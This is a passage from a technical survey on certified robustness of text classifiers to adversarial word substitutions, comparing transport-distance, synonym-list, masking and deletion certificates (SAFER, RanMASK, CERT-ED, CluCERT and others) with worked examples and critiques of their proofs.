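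A different way of counting the votes often improves the limit. The formula assumes that the winner loses votes by the full factor and the runner-up gains by the full factor, although the votes must add up to 100%. If the winner has 95%, all other labels together have 5%, and after the attack they have at most F × 5%. The winner keeps a majority as long as this is below 50%, so F can be anything below 10, not just 4.4. In general, the label is safe if

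total substitution cost < ln(1/(2(1 − p<sub>A</sub>))) / ε.

In the example, the limit rises to 1.15 and covers all the swaps above. When there are many labels and the winner has less than half the votes, only the original formula gives a positive radius. Both formulas are valid, so a method can compute both and use the larger radius.

If ε and the shares are fixed, this limit on the total does not depend on the text's length. Longer texts may still have an advantage, because the mechanism alters every word and a longer text leaves the classifier more evidence to average over.

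The proof uses the pairing of words with the smallest total distance, which is valid only if the classifier ignores word order. For a classifier that reads the words in order, Fernandes and colleagues give a corresponding limit that pairs each word with the one in the same position. The certificate then limits the sum of the distances between these pairs, like the one derived from LipsLev. To certify the plain transport ball with such a classifier, one could shuffle the words of every copy before classifying it, but this would remove any information the classifier gets from word order.

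### When the noise skips the synonyms

The certificate requires a classifier that still gives 95% of its votes to one label after the mechanism has been applied to every word with ε = 2. A vocabulary of four words understates how hard this is. If the vocabulary also contained 50,000 unrelated words, each at a distance of 1.2 from "clever", the mechanism would rarely pick any particular one of them, but it would pick one of them so often that it would keep "clever" only once in about 15,000 draws. The classifier would then receive a string of random words.

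For the mechanism to keep "clever" about half the time, ε has to rise to 18. It then outputs one of the three near-synonyms only 1.6% of the time, and nearly all its other replacements are unrelated words. With p<sub>A</sub> at 95%, the better of the two formulas gives a limit of 0.13, which is too small to cover any of the swaps.

Asghar and colleagues found the same pattern in real embeddings. They ran Fernandes and colleagues' noise mechanism on 5,000 random words at many noise levels, and divided the outputs into the original word, its 100 nearest neighbours and all other words. The near neighbours almost never appeared. With a lot of noise, nearly every output was a distant word, and as the noise fell, the outputs shifted from distant words straight to the original word. In a sentence about a patient "diagnosed with depression", the mechanism replaced "depression" with "evanston". Yue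 and colleagues' mechanism also produced very few near neighbours.

They compare the problem to adding noise to a person's location and reporting the nearest American state. If the person is in Hawaii, moderate noise moves the location into the ocean, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. Noise large enough to reach another state could reach many of them. Almost every word in a high-dimensional embedding is isolated in the same way.

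Their measurements let us calculate how this affects a certificate. In a 300-dimensional version of GloVe, a widely used embedding, the average distance from a word to its nearest neighbour is about 5.8. The noise must therefore move a word more than 2.9 towards that neighbour for the result to be closer to the neighbour than to the original word. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise in that direction and the largest total cost that anyone could certify from 10,000 copies at 95% confidence. Reaching that limit requires all 10,000 copies to get the same label. The limits are derived, not measured, and use the better of the two formulas.

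| ε | Noise in the neighbour's direction | Largest certifiable total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

Certifying a single swap to a nearest neighbour therefore requires ε to be below about 1.3. At that level, the noise in the neighbour's direction is nearly five times the 2.9 needed to leave the original word, and the replacement can be any of 400,000 words. In this embedding, the probability of keeping the original word is comparable to that of choosing a distant one when ε is between about 10 and 20. In that range, the largest certifiable cost is roughly a tenth of the distance to the nearest neighbour.

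Drawing more copies barely helps, because the certifiable cost grows only with the logarithm of their number. At ε = 20, certifying a swap of 5.8 would take about 10<sup>51</sup> copies, all classified the same way. An embedding with fewer dimensions helps more. With 25 dimensions, the noise needed to certify a swap to a nearest neighbour is about 1.4 times half the distance to it, compared with 4.7 times in 300 dimensions. The noise would probably still replace the original word most of the time, and such a small embedding represents meaning less precisely. The averages include many rare words, so common words may have closer neighbours than these figures suggest.

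Asghar and colleagues propose a fix that makes near neighbours appear more often. After finding the word nearest to the noisy vector, their mechanism ranks that word's neighbours and picks one with a probability that falls with its rank. The extra step never uses the original word, so the privacy guarantee still holds, and the certificate would too. But the step does not enlarge the certificate for a given share of votes, and its added randomness gives the classifier no new information about the original text.

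A mechanism that either keeps a word or replaces it with an unrelated one can support a different certificate. Suppose it keeps each word with probability q and otherwise draws a replacement from a distribution that is the same for every word. If an attacker changes k words, the randomised copies of the two texts can differ only when the mechanism keeps at least one of those k. This happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>k</sup>, so no label's share of the votes can change by more than that. With q = 0.1 and p<sub>A</sub> = 95%, five substitutions leave the winning label with at least 54% of the votes. The certificate therefore covers any five substitutions, however far each new word is from the original, if the classifier can predict the label correctly from about a tenth of the text.

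RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them, relies on similar reasoning. When the noise is all-or-nothing like this, counting changed words makes far better use of it than adding up distances.

### Drawing replacements from synonym lists

If the mechanism never draws distant words, they cannot dominate the replacements. The two published methods closest to a transport certificate draw replacements only from synonym lists, and neither measures its radius in embedding distance.

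*Text-CRS* measures its radius in positions along each word's synonym ranking and uses the same ranking to draw replacements. The noise follows a staircase distribution, in which the probability falls in steps as the rank increases, so closer synonyms are drawn more often. Using ranks removes the large gap between a word and its first neighbour that causes problems for the distance-based mechanisms, but the certificate covers only words on the synonym lists.

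A word's nearest-neighbour rank can also depend on which word the ranking starts from. Asghar and colleagues give an example in which word A is word B's second-nearest neighbour, but B is only A's fourth-nearest. Metric differential privacy requires a distance that is the same in both directions, so a mechanism that simply replaced distance with rank would not satisfy it.

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, which measures its radius as a number of changed words. The user chooses a limit k, and the region contains every text that differs from the input by at most k swaps from the synonym lists. WordDP draws copies from this region, favoring those that change the classifier's scores least, regardless of their distance from the input. Calculating the exact probabilities would require running the classifier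 on every text in the region, so the practical version draws copies uniformly and weights each one's scores. Certifying one IMDB review took 6.25 seconds.

The label counts as certified if its average score is more than e<sup>2ε</sup> times the runner-up's. Here ε applies to the whole region rather than to each unit of distance. At ε = 1.5, the winner needs about 20 times the runner-up's score, and WordDP could certify almost none of the IMDB reviews. Lower values of ε make certification easier. On AG News, certified accuracy was usually higher for larger k, although a larger region should be harder to certify. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a larger k also increases the randomness by allowing more replacements in each copy, which makes the copies of different texts more alike.

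The proof appears to have a gap. A privacy guarantee requires that every copy one text can produce can also come from the other, but WordDP draws copies from a region around whichever text it receives. Suppose k is 1 and the attacker changes the first word. WordDP can produce a copy that differs from the original text only in the second word, but it can't produce that copy from the attacked text, which is two swaps away. The copy's probability therefore falls from a positive number to zero, and no finite F covers such a change. The gap closes if k is at least the number of replaceable words and the synonym lists form closed groups, since all the texts in the region then have the same possible copies.

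The experiments are consistent with this concern. Wang and colleagues attacked certified texts with at most k swaps and measured how many still got the correct label. The best results were 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on AG News. They report accuracy close to 100% on the unaltered texts, so valid certificates should have kept it there on both collections. However, the gap in the proof may not be the only cause. The attack, PWWS, takes its synonyms from WordNet, while the paper suggests building the certified lists from GloVe vectors, so some successful attacks may have used words that the certificates did not cover.

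## Certificates based on synonym lists, changed words and edits

Most published certificates for text classifiers limit the replacements an attacker may use, the number of words that may change, or the number of insertions, deletions and replacements, without measuring distances between words. Some work for BERT-sized models on ordinary reviews, which no transport certificate has yet done, but they depend on different assumptions about the attacker.

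### A box around each synonym list

Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace every word in a text at once, but each word only with one from its own synonym list. They certify the text by interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network. The calculation starts with a box around the vectors of each word and its synonyms. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among these vectors to the largest.

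Take the two-word text "clever plot", and suppose each word has one synonym. For illustration, the vectors have only two coordinates.

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| clever | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| smart | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| plot | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| story | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The classifier averages the two vectors to get a point (a, b) and computes two hidden values:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, 2a − b) and h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, b − a + 0.4).

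The margin for "positive" is h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>. For "clever plot", the average is (0.6, 0.2), so h<sub>1</sub> is 1.0, h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and the margin is 1.0. The limits go through the same calculation:

1. Averaging the two boxes puts a between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The value of 2a − b is lowest when a is at its lowest and b at its highest, so h<sub>1</sub> is at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. In the same way, h<sub>2</sub> is at most 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3.
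3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which certifies all four texts.

The smallest actual margin among the four texts is 0.4, for "smart story". The limit is lower because it is the margin at the average (0.4, 0.3), which lies in the box although none of the texts produces it. This gap can leave a safe text without a certificate. If the list for "clever" also contains "incisive", with the vector (0.4, 0.2), the box grows and the lower limit on the margin falls to −0.1. The method can then no longer prove that the six texts are safe, although all of them have margins of at least 0.3.

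In a deeper network, interval bounds also treat the hidden values in a layer as independent. They may combine the lowest value of one with the highest value of another even if no single text produces both, and the resulting error can grow from layer to layer.

### Training on the bound

Interval bounds are almost useless for a network that nobody trained with them in mind. Jia and colleagues certified only 0.1% of IMDB reviews for an ordinary convolutional network. They therefore trained networks to minimise

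(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × the largest loss that the limits allow,

where κ sets the weight of the worst case. This favours networks whose limits stay narrow. Training starts with every box shrunk to the original word's vector and lets the boxes grow to full size while κ rises from zero. When they used full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy fell by five percentage points.

They also put a trainable layer between the pretrained word vectors and the boxes, so training could rearrange the vectors to fit their boxes more closely. Without this layer, they could not certify more than 52.2% of held-out reviews. IMDB has as many positive as negative reviews, so a classifier that gave every review the same label would have a certified accuracy of about 50%.

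| Network | Certified on IMDB, ordinary training | Certified on IMDB, training on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | 0.0% | 63.0% |

These were among the first certificates for word substitutions, and the third row shows an obvious weakness of the approach. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, so the limits pass through hundreds of steps and can widen at each one. Training on the bound also lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, while the ordinary network classified 89% of unseen reviews correctly. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, and Jia and colleagues did not identify the cause.

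Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, with about twice the usual arithmetic in each linear layer. Its main limitation is that it assumes the defender knows the attacker's lists. The lists in the test were also narrower than those in training, because Jia and colleagues removed replacements that a language model considered too unlikely in context. The 74.2% therefore covers only attackers who use the replacements that remained.

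### Why attention is harder

Jia and colleagues also derived interval formulas for attention. A word's attention weight is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits. With these formulas, they certified 72.4% of SNLI sentence pairs for a small attention model when the attacker could change only the second sentence. A word-summing model did about as well, at 72.7%.

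Interval bounds become loose in larger models because they ignore the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a text has 200 words and each attention score may lie between −1 and 1. Each word's weight then lies between 0.0007 and 0.036. If every word contributes the value 1, the output must be exactly 1, but interval bounds put it between 0.14 and 7.2. For scores between −s and s, the upper limit approaches e<sup>2s</sup> as the text gets longer, which is the same kind of exponential that made the transport bounds for attention useless. BERT-base repeats this attention step in 12 layers.

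A method that tracked the total of the weights would avoid this error but would need more calculation per layer. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) describes interval certificates as hard to scale to networks as large as BERT. BERT also splits rarer words into pieces, so a synonym may have more pieces than the word it replaces, and a box around one vector does not cover that change.

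### Random synonyms and overlapping sets

Randomized smoothing avoids both problems because it uses only the labels the network returns. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied it to synonym lists and believed they were the first to certify a system as large as BERT with useful accuracy. Their method makes copies of a text by replacing every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its replacement set.

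The proof depends on how much the replacement sets of two synonyms overlap. Suppose the set for "clever" is "clever", "smart", "sharp" and "incisive", and the set for "smart" is "smart", "clever", "sharp" and "bright". The sets share three of their four words, so if the attacker replaces "clever" with "smart", one can pair the copies of the two texts so that three quarters of the pairs are identical. No label's share of the votes can then change by more than a quarter.

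When the attacker changes several words, two paired copies are identical only if the draws agree at every changed position, so the overlaps multiply. Let q<sub>i</sub> be the overlap between word i's set and that of its least similar synonym, as a share of the set. The attacker can change any label's share by at most

Q = 1 − q<sub>1</sub>q<sub>2</sub> … q<sub>n</sub>.

The winner's vote share may fall by Q and the runner-up's may rise by Q, so the text is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Q. Copies that only one of the two texts can produce count fully against the certificate, a correction that WordDP's privacy-based proof lacks. Ye and colleagues prove that the limit cannot be improved using only the classifier's vote shares.

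This requirement is hard to meet for long texts. A lead cannot exceed 100%, so the product of the overlaps must be above one half. If a word and its synonym have replacement sets of 100 words that differ in one word, their overlap is 0.99. Sixty-nine such words push the product below one half, and an average IMDB review has 231 words. A long review can therefore get a certificate only if most of its words either have no synonyms or have the same replacement set as all their synonyms.

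Ye and colleagues build their sets to make this common. They count two words as synonyms if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, then follow chains of synonyms from each word and put the 100 most similar words in the chain into its set. If a chain has 100 words or fewer, all its words have the same set, and swapping them doesn't change the votes. This is close to giving all linked words one vector, which would have merged "good" with "bad" in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary. The cap of 100 words limits such merging, but it also makes some sets overlap only partly.

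The size of the sets matters a great deal. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues found:

| Largest replacement set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 100 words | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 1,000 words | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Small sets overlap too little for a proof, and very large ones turn the copies into text that the network can't classify.

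With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 87.35%. In the same set-up, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an ordinary BERT classifier from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, the convolutional network reached only 24.92%, but this was higher than the 14.00% reached by Jia and colleagues' method.

Ye and colleagues ran that interval method on IMDB and certified 79.74% of the reviews, compared with 74.2% in the original paper. The two papers used different synonym lists and samples of reviews, so a gap of a few points between certified accuracies from different papers means little.

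One certificate takes 5,000 runs of the classifier and has a 1% chance of error. With two labels, the observed lead must exceed 2Q by 4.6 percentage points to allow for sampling error. The defender must again know the attacker's synonym table, which Zeng and colleagues call unrealistic. An attacker may use a longer list, generate replacements with BERT or misspell words, and the certificate does not cover a text with even one replacement from outside the table.

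### Hiding most of the text

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues propose instead, needs no synonym table. In each copy of the text, it replaces a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, with a mask symbol, which BERT already learned to handle in pretraining. The certificate covers every text with the same number of words that differs from the original in at most d of them, whatever the new words are.

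Suppose a text has h words and each copy leaves k of them visible. The probability that all d changed words are hidden is

C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h. For a news story of 40 words with 90% hidden, four words stay visible. If the attacker changes five words, all five are hidden in C(35, 4)/C(40, 4) = 52,360/91,390 of the copies, or 57.3%. Those copies are the same for both texts, so they get the same labels. The winning label can lose votes only in the other 42.7%, and it keeps its majority if it started with more than 92.7%.

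Zeng and colleagues require a smaller winning share than this. The winner can lose only votes it had, so they multiply the 42.7% by β, the winner's share among copies in which at least one changed word is visible. They estimated β by picking the changed positions at random and found that β was almost equal to the winner's overall share. They then used the overall share in place of β, which lowers the requirement in the example from 92.7% to 87.3%.

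But an attacker does not pick positions at random. Suppose there are two labels and the story has five key words. The classifier is always right when its input includes at least one of them and right 80% of the time otherwise. The correct label then gets 42.7% + 0.8 × 57.3% = 88.5% of the votes, which is enough for a certificate under the weaker rule. If the attacker replaces the five key words with others that always produce the wrong label, the correct label gets only 0.8 × 57.3% = 45.8%, and the prediction flips. Setting β to 1 makes the proof valid again. The published radii use the estimate instead, so some may be too large.

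Zeng and colleagues report that they certified more than half of the AG News stories against any five changed words when they hid 90% or 95% of the words in each story. With 90% hidden, the classifier labelled 91.1% of unaltered stories correctly, compared with 96.2% with 40% hidden. On the short film reviews of SST-2, they certified more than half against any two changed words with 70% or 80% hidden. Accuracy was then between 81% and 84%, compared with 92.4% when they hid few words. With 90% hidden, accuracy fell to 49.6%, no better than guessing. A few visible words usually reveal the topic of a news story, but the sentiment of a review may depend on one or two words that are hidden in most copies.

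Each certificate takes 6,000 runs of the classifier, 1,000 to pick the label and 5,000 to estimate its share. The defender only has to assume a limit on the number of changed words.

Zeng and colleagues also found a reason not to judge smoothed classifiers by their accuracy under attack. On AG News, *SAFER* kept 78.6% accuracy against TextFooler when the copies voted, but only 26.1% when the classifier averaged the copies' scores. They explain that the votes are often almost unanimous, so changing one word has no visible effect and a greedy search has no basis for choosing which change to keep. An attack that changes several words at a time would be less likely to get stuck.

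### Smoothing a large language model

*CluCERT*, from Wang and colleagues, applies this approach to ChatGPT-3.5, an older model available to them only through its public interface. A language model first ranks the words of a text by importance and removes the less important ones. The method then makes copies of the shortened text and replaces random words in each with synonyms, mostly from WordNet, so that the classifier receives ordinary sentences instead of mask symbols. Finally, it groups the copies by meaning and takes a vote over the predictions for the largest group.

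The table gives the average number of changed words that Wang and colleagues report as certified. GSM8K is a collection of mathematical word problems. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that asks a language model to fill in the hidden words. All the methods used the same shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
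| *CluCERT* without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| *CluCERT* | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of *CluCERT*'s gain over RanMASK comes from filling in synonyms, and the proof appears to fail at this step. It assumes that two texts produce the same copy whenever all the changed words are hidden, which is true if the filled-in words depend only on the visible ones. But if the method fills a gap with a synonym of the hidden word, and the attacker has changed that word, the gap gets a synonym of the attacker's word. The copies can then differ even though every changed word is hidden. The overlap calculation in *SAFER* accounts for this effect, while *CluCERT* has no such term.

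Wang and colleagues replace β with the same estimate that Zeng and colleagues use, and acknowledge that it assumes independence. Their proof also compares vote shares among all the copies, but the algorithm counts votes only in the largest group, and an attack may change which group is largest.

The GSM8K result suggests that it is safer to read these radii as estimates of how stable the model is under typical synonym swaps than as guarantees. A certificate against any single changed word would cover replacing "three" with "five" in a problem, so the majority answer would have to stay the same even though the correct answer would usually change.

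*CluCERT* generates 1,000 copies per text. It looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model, which makes it about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise by Wang and colleagues' estimate. Certifying one text can still take hundreds of paid calls to a language model.

### Deleting words instead of hiding them

RanMASK's certificate does not cover even a single inserted word, because it compares the two texts position by position. *CERT-ED* solves this by deleting each word from a copy of the text independently with probability p. The remaining words close up in their original order, so the classifier cannot see where words were deleted.

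If an attacker substitutes r words, a copy loses all r of them with probability p<sup>r</sup>. As with random replacement by unrelated words, each label's share therefore changes by at most 1 − p<sup>r</sup>. If the winner leads the runner-up by m, the label is safe as long as m > 2(1 − p<sup>r</sup>), which means

p<sup>r</sup> > 1 − m/2.

With p = 0.9 and vote shares of 95% and 5%, m is 0.9 and r can be as large as 5.

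Insertions need no extra noise. If the attacker inserts r words, a copy loses all of them with probability p<sup>r</sup>, and the remaining words are distributed exactly like a copy of the original text. Deletions work the same way in reverse, since a random copy of the original may lose the words that the attacker removed. With the same shares, the formulas in *CERT-ED* allow up to 6 insertions alone, 21 deletions alone, or 5 edits in any mixture. Substitutions are the most damaging because each one removes a word and adds another.

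*CERT-ED* compares its method with RanMASK on five collections of texts, using RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, as the classifier for both. Two of these, LUN and SatNews, contain reliable and unreliable news. For each method, the table shows the accuracy on unaltered texts and the radius certified for at least half of the texts.

| Collection | Average words | RanMASK accuracy | CERT-ED accuracy | RanMASK radius (changed words) | CERT-ED radius (edits) |
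|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 93.91% | 93.33% | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 86.87% | 88.26% | 2 | 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 97.65% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 97.91% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 90.10% | 92.07% | 7 | 8 |

An equal radius is a stronger result for CERT-ED, because its edits include insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. CERT-ED was also more accurate than RanMASK on all four collections of longer texts. A long text with 90% of its words hidden consists mostly of mask symbols, which may confuse the classifier. On short news stories, RanMASK may benefit from preserving the text's length, which can carry some information.

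The RanMASK radius of 2 on AG News is well below the 5 that Zeng and colleagues report, partly because of the amount of masking. In their results, the setting with the same accuracy of 93.9% has a radius of 3. The remaining difference of one may be a counting error, because the procedure they describe raises the number of changed words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed. This would explain why they report a radius of 1 with only 40% of each story hidden, even though both rules require a changed word to be hidden in more than half of the copies. The correct radii may therefore be 4 on AG News and 1 on SST-2, rather than the reported 5 and 2.

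To certify a text, CERT-ED runs the classifier 5,000 times on short copies of it. The short copies probably explain why CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK. This speed put CERT-ED at a disadvantage in the experiments with real attacks, because each attack had ten minutes per text. In that time Clare, which can insert words as well as replace them, queried CERT-ED 8,891 times on average, but RanMASK only 4,253 times. Clare left CERT-ED with 67.9% accuracy on AG News and RanMASK with 77.3%, even though RanMASK has no certificate against insertions.

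### A deletion rate that depends on length

A fixed deletion rate leaves more words in long texts than in short ones. At 90%, a 40-word story keeps about 4 words and a 400-word article about 40, which is often more than the classifier needs. If the classifier can still give 95% of its votes to the correct label from 20 words, the deletion rate for the article can rise to 95%. The formula above then allows 11 edits instead of 5.

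*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate vary with the length of the text. This complicates the proof, because inserting or deleting a word changes the length and therefore the rate. A copy that both texts can produce then has a different probability under each. Huang and colleagues derive a limit that depends only on the vote share, the two lengths and the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. They can therefore check each combination of the numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of each altered text. Five edits give 21 combinations, and checking them takes only arithmetic, with no further runs of the classifier.

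An attacker who only substitutes words one for one cannot change the text's length, so the original and altered texts have the same deletion rate. The simpler formula from CERT-ED then still holds, with p set to the rate for that length.

Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts in the certified region was up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than with the best earlier certificates, with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. On SatNews, CERT-ED's radius of 8 edits corresponds to a region of about 10<sup>55</sup> texts, so each edit adds almost seven orders of magnitude, mainly because the new word can be any of about 50,000. At that rate, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude amounts to only four or five more edits.

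## What each kind of certified region contains

Similar certified percentages for different distances can describe very different regions. Zeng and colleagues reported that RanMASK certified more than half of a set of short film reviews against changes to any two words. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary BERT classifier was safe on 60% of a similar set against any two swaps from a synonym list. For a 20-word review with five synonyms per word, the region allowing up to two listed swaps contains 4,851 texts. If the replacements can be any words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, the region contains about 475 billion.

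### Three regions around a 20-word text

Suppose each word in a 20-word text has five synonyms at a distance of 0.5, and every other word is at a distance of 10. One certificate limits the total distance of the substitutions to 2.2 and keeps every word in its position. Another allows any two words to change, and a third allows every word to change to one of its five synonyms.

| Altered text | Total cost | Cost limit of 2.2 | Any two words | Synonym lists |
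|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 1 | covered | covered | covered |
| Four synonyms | 2 | covered | not covered | covered |
| Twenty synonyms | 10 | not covered | not covered | covered |
| One unrelated word | 10 | not covered | covered | not covered |
| Texts in the region | | 3.2 million | 475 billion | 3.7 quadrillion |

Only the 4,851 texts with at most two synonym swaps are in all three regions. Replacing all 20 words with synonyms has exactly the same total transport cost as inserting one unrelated word, so any limit on that cost allows both or excludes both.

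In this example, the synonym-list region contains the transport region, because every word within 2.2 of an original word is on that word's list. In a real embedding, some close neighbours will be missing from the lists, and then neither region contains the other. The plain transport distance ignores word position, so its region would also contain every reordering of the text. A text of 20 different words has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings, all at distance zero from each other.

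### Converting one limit into another

With positions fixed, the total cost is the sum of the distances between each old word and its replacement. Let D be the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary and δ the smallest. Changing k words then costs at least kδ and at most kD, which gives two conversions:

- A certificate for every total cost below C covers any k swaps if kD < C.
- A certificate for any k changed words covers every text with a total cost below (k + 1)δ, because a text outside its region has at least k + 1 changes.

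In the example, D is 10 and δ is 0.5. The cost limit of 2.2 doesn't guarantee even one arbitrary swap. The two-word certificate covers every total cost below 1.5, but covering every cost up to 2.2 requires a four-word certificate, since 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. A cost limit must exceed 20 to cover any two swaps, and it then also covers all 20 synonym swaps at once.

Both conversions can be tighter if they use the distances from each word in the text to its nearest and farthest possible replacements. A cost limit covers any k swaps if it exceeds the sum of the k largest distances to a farthest replacement. A k-word certificate covers every cost below the sum of the k + 1 smallest distances to a nearest replacement.

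A synonym-list certificate covers all substitutions whose total distance is less than the smallest distance from any word in the text to an unlisted replacement. That smallest distance is 10 in the example, but it falls to 0.6 if one unlisted word lies 0.6 from any of the 20 words. These conversions are not published theorems, but each follows directly from adding up the distances.

### Adding distances or adding their squares

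Some certificates in embedding space use the same distances between words but combine them differently. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, present Text-RS, a randomized smoothing method that is separate from *Text-CRS* and adds normally distributed noise to the word vectors. Its guarantee holds when the square root of the sum of the squared word distances is within a limit. This quantity is the straight-line distance between the two texts when each text's word vectors are joined into one long vector.

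Four synonym swaps of 0.5 each give a joint distance of 1.0 and a total cost of 2.0. A limit of 2.2 allows 19 of these swaps when it applies to the joint distance and four when it applies to the total cost.

The joint distance is never larger than the total cost, so a certificate for a joint distance of r also covers every text with a total cost below r. A valid certificate of this kind is therefore also a transport certificate with positions fixed, although Zhang and colleagues don't present it as one. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate, its radius is

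r = (σ/2) (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p<sub>B</sub>)),

where Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With vote shares of 95% and 5%, r is 1.64σ.

This needs much less noise than the privacy mechanism of Fernandes and colleagues. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the largest radius that can be certified at 95% confidence is about 3.4σ. In the 300-dimensional GloVe embedding, a word is on average 5.8 from its nearest neighbour, so covering one swap at that distance requires a σ of about 1.7. The privacy mechanism needs noise with a standard deviation of about 13.6 in the neighbour's direction, eight times as much. The classifier would still have to label nearly every noisy copy correctly. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy under attack, not certified radii.

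The proof for Text-RS also seems to have a gap. It assumes that the original and altered texts receive the same noise, but the method sets each word's noise according to the distances to its synonyms. A substitution can therefore change the noise as well as the vector. The formula above would hold if the method used one noise level for all words.

### How far apart real words lie

The example makes unrelated words 20 times as far away as synonyms. This ratio determines whether a transport region can include several synonym swaps and still exclude swaps to unrelated words. If the ratio is ρ, a limit just large enough for k synonym swaps allows about k/ρ swaps to unrelated words, rounded down.

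Published measurements suggest that a ratio of 20 is far too high. In the sentences that Kusner and colleagues compared, words moved an average of 1.07 to reach a sentence with nearly the same meaning and 1.63 to reach an unrelated one, a ratio of about 1.5. If unrelated words in the 20-word example were 0.75 away instead of 10, the limit of 2.2 would cover any two swaps, so the transport region would contain all 475 billion texts in the two-word region.

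The distance from a word to its synonyms varies little. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance in GloVe from each word in the IMDB reviews to its first four synonyms. Most distances were close to the average, and the four averages were close to one another. Asghar and colleagues found a similar pattern among nearest neighbours in several embeddings. The distance to the first neighbour was much larger than the gap between one neighbour and the next, and it grew with the number of dimensions.

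If a word's synonyms are all about equally distant from it, a limit on total distance acts much like a limit on the number of synonym swaps. Measuring distances then adds little beyond what a synonym list and a maximum number of changes already provide.

Training can increase the ratio. Text-RS adds a term to the training loss that pulls each word towards its synonyms and pushes it away from randomly chosen other words. With a convolutional network on IMDB, this term raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 76.9% to 81.8%, and accuracy on unaltered reviews from 85.6% to 86.7%. Because the term moves synonyms closer together, a ball of the same radius contains more synonym swaps, so radii from two classifiers are comparable only if both are measured in the same fixed embedding.

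### How far words can move before the label changes

*Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* measured safe distances in embedding space for convolutional networks and LSTMs. It computes a lower bound by moving the vectors of chosen words and passing linear bounds through the network to prove that the label cannot change. It finds an upper bound by searching each word's nearest neighbours for a replacement that has a suitable part of speech and changes the label.

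The table gives the averages for single-word changes with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. The study scales every coordinate to a range of 1, so no two words can be more than √50 (about 7.07) apart. SST contains film-review sentences, and NEWS contains very short news texts in seven classes.

| Collection | Longest text used | Accuracy | Movement proved safe | Distance to nearest label-changing word found |
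|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 100 words | 75.8% | 0.133 | 0.39 |
| SST | 25 words | 82.4% | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| NEWS | 14 words | 62.5% | 0.013 | 0.405 |

The last column averages only over words for which the search succeeded, while the proved movement averages over all words tested. The gap between them is still clearly much wider for short texts. The average distance to a label-changing word is about three times the proved movement on IMDB and about thirty times on NEWS. That distance is nearly the same in all three collections, which fits the finding that a word's neighbours are all about equally far away.

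On IMDB, the proved movement is only 1.9% of the largest possible distance, so certifying a review against any single-word swap would require a radius about 53 times as large. The same study proved this property for some reviews using a different embedding, trained together with the classifier. When that embedding had ten dimensions, the average safe movement on IMDB was 2.13 out of a possible 3.16. For some words the safe movement exceeded that maximum, so no replacement for such a word can change the label.

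These large radii depend on an embedding that captures little except whether a word is positive or negative. That is enough for film reviews, where the ten-dimensional version reached 78.8% accuracy, but on the four topics of AG News it reached only 49.1%, compared with 89.2% for 50-dimensional GloVe. Reporting a certified radius without the accuracy on unaltered texts can therefore make a poor classifier look good.

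The results for changing several words at once suggest that total movement is a natural quantity to limit. On AG News with 50-dimensional GloVe, the average movement proved safe for each changed word was 0.04 for one word, 0.02 for two, 0.013 for three, 0.009 for four and 0.008 for five, measured as the largest change in any coordinate. Multiplying each figure by the number of words gives a total between 0.036 and 0.04. The proofs cover only chosen positions, so they don't certify the whole text against every way of dividing that total among its words.

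### Trying every text in the region

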